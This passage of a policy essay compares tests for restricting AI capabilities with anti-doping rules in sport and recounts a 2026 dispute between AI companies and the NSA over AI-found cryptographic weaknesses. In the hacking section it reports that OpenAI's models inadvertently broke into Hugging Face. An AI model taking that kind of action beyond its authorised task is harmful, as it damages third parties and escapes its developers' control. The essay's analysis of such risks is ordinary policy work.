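But a government can impose an urgent ban and still explain it. The EU's procedural rules allow authorities to act first when a danger is urgent, as long as they hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the decision. The Center for American Progress similarly proposes that Congress give the US president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Commerce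 could still have banned the two models on 12 June under the EU rules or the Center's proposal, but it would have had to explain why.

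## What would each test restrict today, and where does the comparison with sport fail?

Five AI capabilities are useful test cases at the end of 2026: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, automating AI research, mass persuasion, and finding weaknesses in cryptography (the mathematics used to keep data private and verify who sent it). The EU's compute threshold, OpenAI's five criteria and the American bill's list of traits give different results for some of them. A two-of-three test modelled on the one in sport would give a fourth set of results.

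### A two-of-three test for AI

The test below is only an illustration. A capability would be eligible for restriction if it met any two of these criteria:

1. *Real addition*: it lets people do something that they couldn't do as well, or as cheaply, with what is already available.
2. *Severe harm*: it could plausibly lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the same level that OpenAI uses.
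3. *Conflict with a public value*: using it conflicts with a value that the legislature wrote down in advance.

Suppose the legislature has written down two values: people must be able to oversee and stop AI systems, and nobody may covertly manipulate voters. It left out safety so that a danger can't count twice, as a health risk can in the anti-doping test.

### Evidence on the five capabilities

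The evidence on biological weapons is still mostly the kind Bengio and colleagues describe, where companies can't rule out that a model would help novices. That falls well short of showing that a novice with a chatbot could make a working weapon, which nobody could safely test in full. But OpenAI's criteria and the illustrative test both require a plausible route to the harm, not a demonstrated one, so the capability could still be listed under either.

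The evidence for hacking is firmer because AI models have already done it outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. Because OpenAI didn't intend the attack, the incident is evidence of what its models tend to do as well as what they can do.

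At the start of September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company planned to release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Its 2025 guideline was to halt development of such a model until the company had specified safeguards, so it had presumably done so by then.

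For AI research, the best evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, well short of the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI's Critical threshold requires. OpenAI's models are probably at the High level if they help its researchers about as much as Anthropic's models help theirs.

The evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-written content can change people's beliefs about as well as human-written content in experiments, but that manipulation with AI is not yet widespread in the real world. A single AI-written message may therefore add little to what a human propagandist can do. If AI does add something, it is the ability to hold millions of separate conversations cheaply.

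The first public evidence for cryptography came in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find better attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) had announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

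### The results

Under the illustrative test, the five capabilities score as follows.

| Capability | Real addition? | Severe harm? | Conflict with a stated value? | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes, for novices | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Yes, but fading | Yes | Arguable | Yes, for now |
| Automating AI research | Yes | Uncertain | Yes, if people can't keep up | Yes |
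| Mass persuasion | Only in scale and cost | Unlikely | Yes, if covert | Borderline |
| Finding weaknesses in cryptography | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for now |

The next table compares these answers with those of the other three tests. The compute threshold applies to a whole model, so its column describes which models the threshold would cover among those with the capability.

| Capability | EU compute threshold | OpenAI's five criteria | American bill | Illustrative two-of-three test |
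|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Large general models, but not small biological ones | Listed | Listed | Eligible |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Large models | Listed | Listed | Eligible for now |
| Automating AI research | Large models | Listed | Listed | Eligible |
| Mass persuasion | Large models, but not small persuasive ones | Not listed | Only through deception | Borderline |
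| Finding weaknesses in cryptography | Large models | Probably, as part of cybersecurity | Not clearly listed | Eligible for now |

The tests mostly agree about biological weapons, hacking and AI research. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests were written with the same few dangers in mind, and the illustrative test uses OpenAI's figures for severe harm. The consequences of the same answer also range from extra testing to prison, depending on the test.

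The compute threshold applies regardless of which of these capabilities a model has. It would almost certainly cover the leading models of 2026 whether or not they were good at virology. That is acceptable for triggering a duty to run tests, but it would be a poor way to decide which abilities a company must keep from its customers.

The tests differ most clearly on mass persuasion. OpenAI leaves it out, and the only similar known trait in the American bill is the capacity to deceive humans, which might not cover a campaign that persuades people with true but carefully selected facts.

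Under the illustrative test, whether persuasion qualifies for restriction depends on whether doing an old thing far more cheaply is judged a real addition, and on whether the legislature listed covert manipulation beforehand. If it had listed only human oversight, persuasion would meet at most one criterion. The third criterion gives the legislature, which writes the list of values, much of the power that WADA has over the spirit of sport, but the legislature has to use that power in public and before it knows which capabilities will come up.

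The compute threshold could miss small models that are highly persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training could make a model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Training a model of that size on roughly 15 trillion tokens would take about 7% of the compute set as the EU threshold.

Cryptography is the hardest case for OpenAI's criteria. It would most naturally fall under cybersecurity, which is already on the company's list, but if OpenAI assessed it separately, it would meet several criteria fairly easily. Someone who broke widely used encryption could read private messages or forge payments, and the damage could easily reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Human experts found weaknesses before 2021 too, but ordinary criminals couldn't hire a team of them for the price of a subscription.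 Organisations can remedy the problem by switching to newer encryption, but that doesn't protect messages an attacker has already copied.

Measurability is the weak point. Cryptographer Matthew Green explains on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, is very easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtle speed-up like the AES result is harder to verify because, although a computer can check the proof, human experts often still have to check that the theorem is the right one. A test that finds nothing is harder still to interpret, because nobody knows in advance whether a cipher has a weakness to find.

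The compute threshold has a gap here too, because it counts only the computing power used to train a model. A company's ability to break a cipher may depend mostly on how much computing power it uses to run the model on the problem.

The American bill's apparent omission of cryptography probably makes little difference. Prosecutors could try to treat code-breaking as hacking. If that failed, they could still rely on another listed trait, since the bill bans any system that has even one. A leading model that can find weaknesses in encryption can almost certainly help automate AI research, which is on the list. The omission would matter mainly for a specialised system that did only cryptography.

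### When a capability stops being new

Three of the four capabilities that clearly qualify under the illustrative test (biological weapons, hacking and cryptography) qualify because they meet the first two criteria. If one of them became widely available, it would no longer be a real addition to what people can already do. It would then drop off the list, despite being no less dangerous, because it would meet only the criterion for severe harm.

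Hacking may be the first to reach this point. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets such as hospitals and water treatment plants. The companies expect AI to make sophisticated hacking cheaper and more accessible, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). This is a forecast, not a measurement, and it comes from companies that build and sell the technology, though many of them can see how customers use it.

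If hacking stopped being new, its place on the list would depend on whether it conflicts with human oversight. Someone could cite the Hugging Face incident to argue that it does. Others would reply that a person who deliberately uses a model to break into a hospital's computers is fully in control of the model. The vaguest criterion would then decide the case, much as the spirit of sport did for cannabis once WADA's experts doubted that the drug improves performance.

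There is a good argument for taking a capability off the restricted list, because keeping one company's model away from criminals prevents little if they can download another that is just as good. But the rule gives developers an incentive to release first. Once one company has released a dangerous model, its competitors can say that theirs add no further danger.

OpenAI's 2021 baseline avoids part of this problem, because a risk still counts as new even if another company's model already poses it. But a capability could then meet the criterion indefinitely, even after everyone has it. OpenAI's separate exception for competitors' releases partly makes up for this.

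A regulator could choose a baseline between the tools of 2021 and everything now available. The baseline would include only alternatives that the regulator can't restrict, such as ordinary software and models whose weights are already public. It would exclude models that other companies still host on their own machines. A capability would then stay on the list for as long as the restriction could keep it from people, and one company's early release of a model it hosts wouldn't exempt every other company.

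A capability can also become less dangerous because its targets have changed. If everyone moved to encryption without the newly found weaknesses, the ability to exploit them would matter much less. Similarly, WADA removed finasteride from its banned list after laboratories learned to detect doping despite the drug's masking effect.

### The dispute over cryptography

The dispute began privately in the summer of 2026. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared,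 among other things, that China might steal the work.

On 2 December, the NSA urged a faster move to *post-quantum cryptography*, methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The government and technology companies announced that some important protocols were weaker than people had thought, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official US post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

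The statement did not announce a pause. But Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei is less certain that every company stopped.

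The NSA was also considering three longer-lasting restrictions, according to the same sources:

- people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work;
- the agency would get the first look at any significant code-breaking result;
- companies would limit how far their customers could use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Security clearances are common for private employees on government projects, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

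OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work is done and who sees the results. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

Soghoian is probably right about the long run, since anyone can find a weakness in a cipher. But the government may only need to give people time to replace the vulnerable systems. By some estimates, Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones, and one of the Reuters sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Keeping the methods secret might slow a competitor, but pausing the research doesn't slow one who is working independently, and it delays the people who are looking for weaknesses in order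 to fix them.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) draws the most useful distinction, between disclosing discoveries carefully and slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and supports close coordination between AI companies and security agencies. But cryptographers trust a system because it has survived years of serious attempts to break it, so an agency that stops those attempts removes that reason for trust. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but other cryptographers hold similar views.

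Green thought in July that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at code-breaking (quoted in Willison, 2026). Organisations were already choosing new methods to replace the old ones, and finding a flaw in HAWK before people rely on it is much less disruptive than finding it afterwards. That argument is weaker for systems already in use, because an attacker can exploit a flaw in them as soon as someone finds it.

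All four tests miss Goldwasser's distinction, because a regulator applying them would judge whether a capability or model is dangerous rather than what people do with the results. Listing "finding weaknesses in cryptography" would restrict researchers who test new standards as well as criminals. A narrower entry could cover helping customers develop attacks on widely used systems, with an exception for authorised testing. WADA made a similar exception for diagnostic use when it banned carbon monoxide, and an AI regulator would have the same difficulty telling permitted use from prohibited use.

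### Where the comparison with sport fails

Most of the lessons from doping depend on features of sport that AI lacks. Doping mainly endangers the athletes who do it, although it also cheats their rivals, whereas AI misuse mostly harms people who never agreed to the risk. This difference strengthens the case for a harm criterion, because critics can't object, as some do in sport, that adults should be free to take risks with their own bodies. But it weakens the case for monitoring a capability for years before restricting it. WADA monitored tramadol for twelve years while cyclists raced on it. A regulator that did the same with tools for attacking hospitals would be risking patients' lives.

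Restricting something harmless also does more harm in AI than in sport. Most people outside sport never notice when WADA bans a drug, whereas a mistaken ban on a leading AI model would affect millions of users. Because both kinds of mistake do more harm in AI, and nobody knows how much more, sport's record is a poor guide to how cautious an AI regulator should be.

AI capabilities also differ from steroids in that they come in degrees and usually belong to models that do many useful things. Sanders and Casar want a new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks. It is hard to see how a developer could remove that ability without also removing the ability to conduct authorised attacks, because both require the same skill.

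This weakens the case for copying a list of named items. But sport has also had to regulate things that vary by degree, such as testosterone, caffeine and red blood cells, and its limits worked worst for these. Those warnings apply even more strongly to AI, because AI capabilities lack the agreed units that laboratories use to measure concentrations.

Sport's rules also rest on agreement. Athletes accept the Code as a condition of competing, and one organisation writes the list for nearly every country. An AI developer in China has made no such agreement with the NSA. Even American companies rely on foreign experts, who would need exemptions under the proposed rules. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

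Sport is therefore much weaker evidence that one list could govern the whole field of AI. The case for copying WADA's final, unappealable decisions is also much weaker, because a government imposes its rules on companies that never agreed to them. The sponsors of the American bill recognise that AI has no common authority, and would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The lack of a common authority strengthens the case for publishing the criteria and the list, as WADA does, because other countries can copy or join a published list. They can't copy or join what VandeHei calls, in some ways, "a secret regulatory regime", in which the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

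Testing is another large difference. Accredited laboratories that analyse the same urine sample for a known steroid will normally agree, but two teams that test the same AI model may not, because each chooses its own tasks, tools and instructions. OpenAI tries to find the most an attacker could get out of a model by testing a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. The company still treats the result as only a lower bound.

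This weakens the case for automatic penalties like those in sport. The lesson from meldonium was to check what a test result means before punishing anyone for it, and AI regulators have even more reason to do that than WADA did.

Finally, AI changes too quickly for a yearly list. Only about four months passed between Anthropic's first results on HAWK and AES and the NSA's public warning. On WADA's usual timetable, a capability that appeared in October might not be restricted for more than a year, and by then several competitors might have it. WADA can revise its list sooner, but it seldom needs to.

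A yearly schedule is therefore a poor model for AI, although a fixed review date is still useful. Speed also strengthens the case for similarity clauses and makes removals more urgent. WADA's entries stay on the list until someone removes them. An AI regulator could give each entry an expiry date, perhaps a year away, and renew the restriction only if it could publish a fresh reason for doing so.
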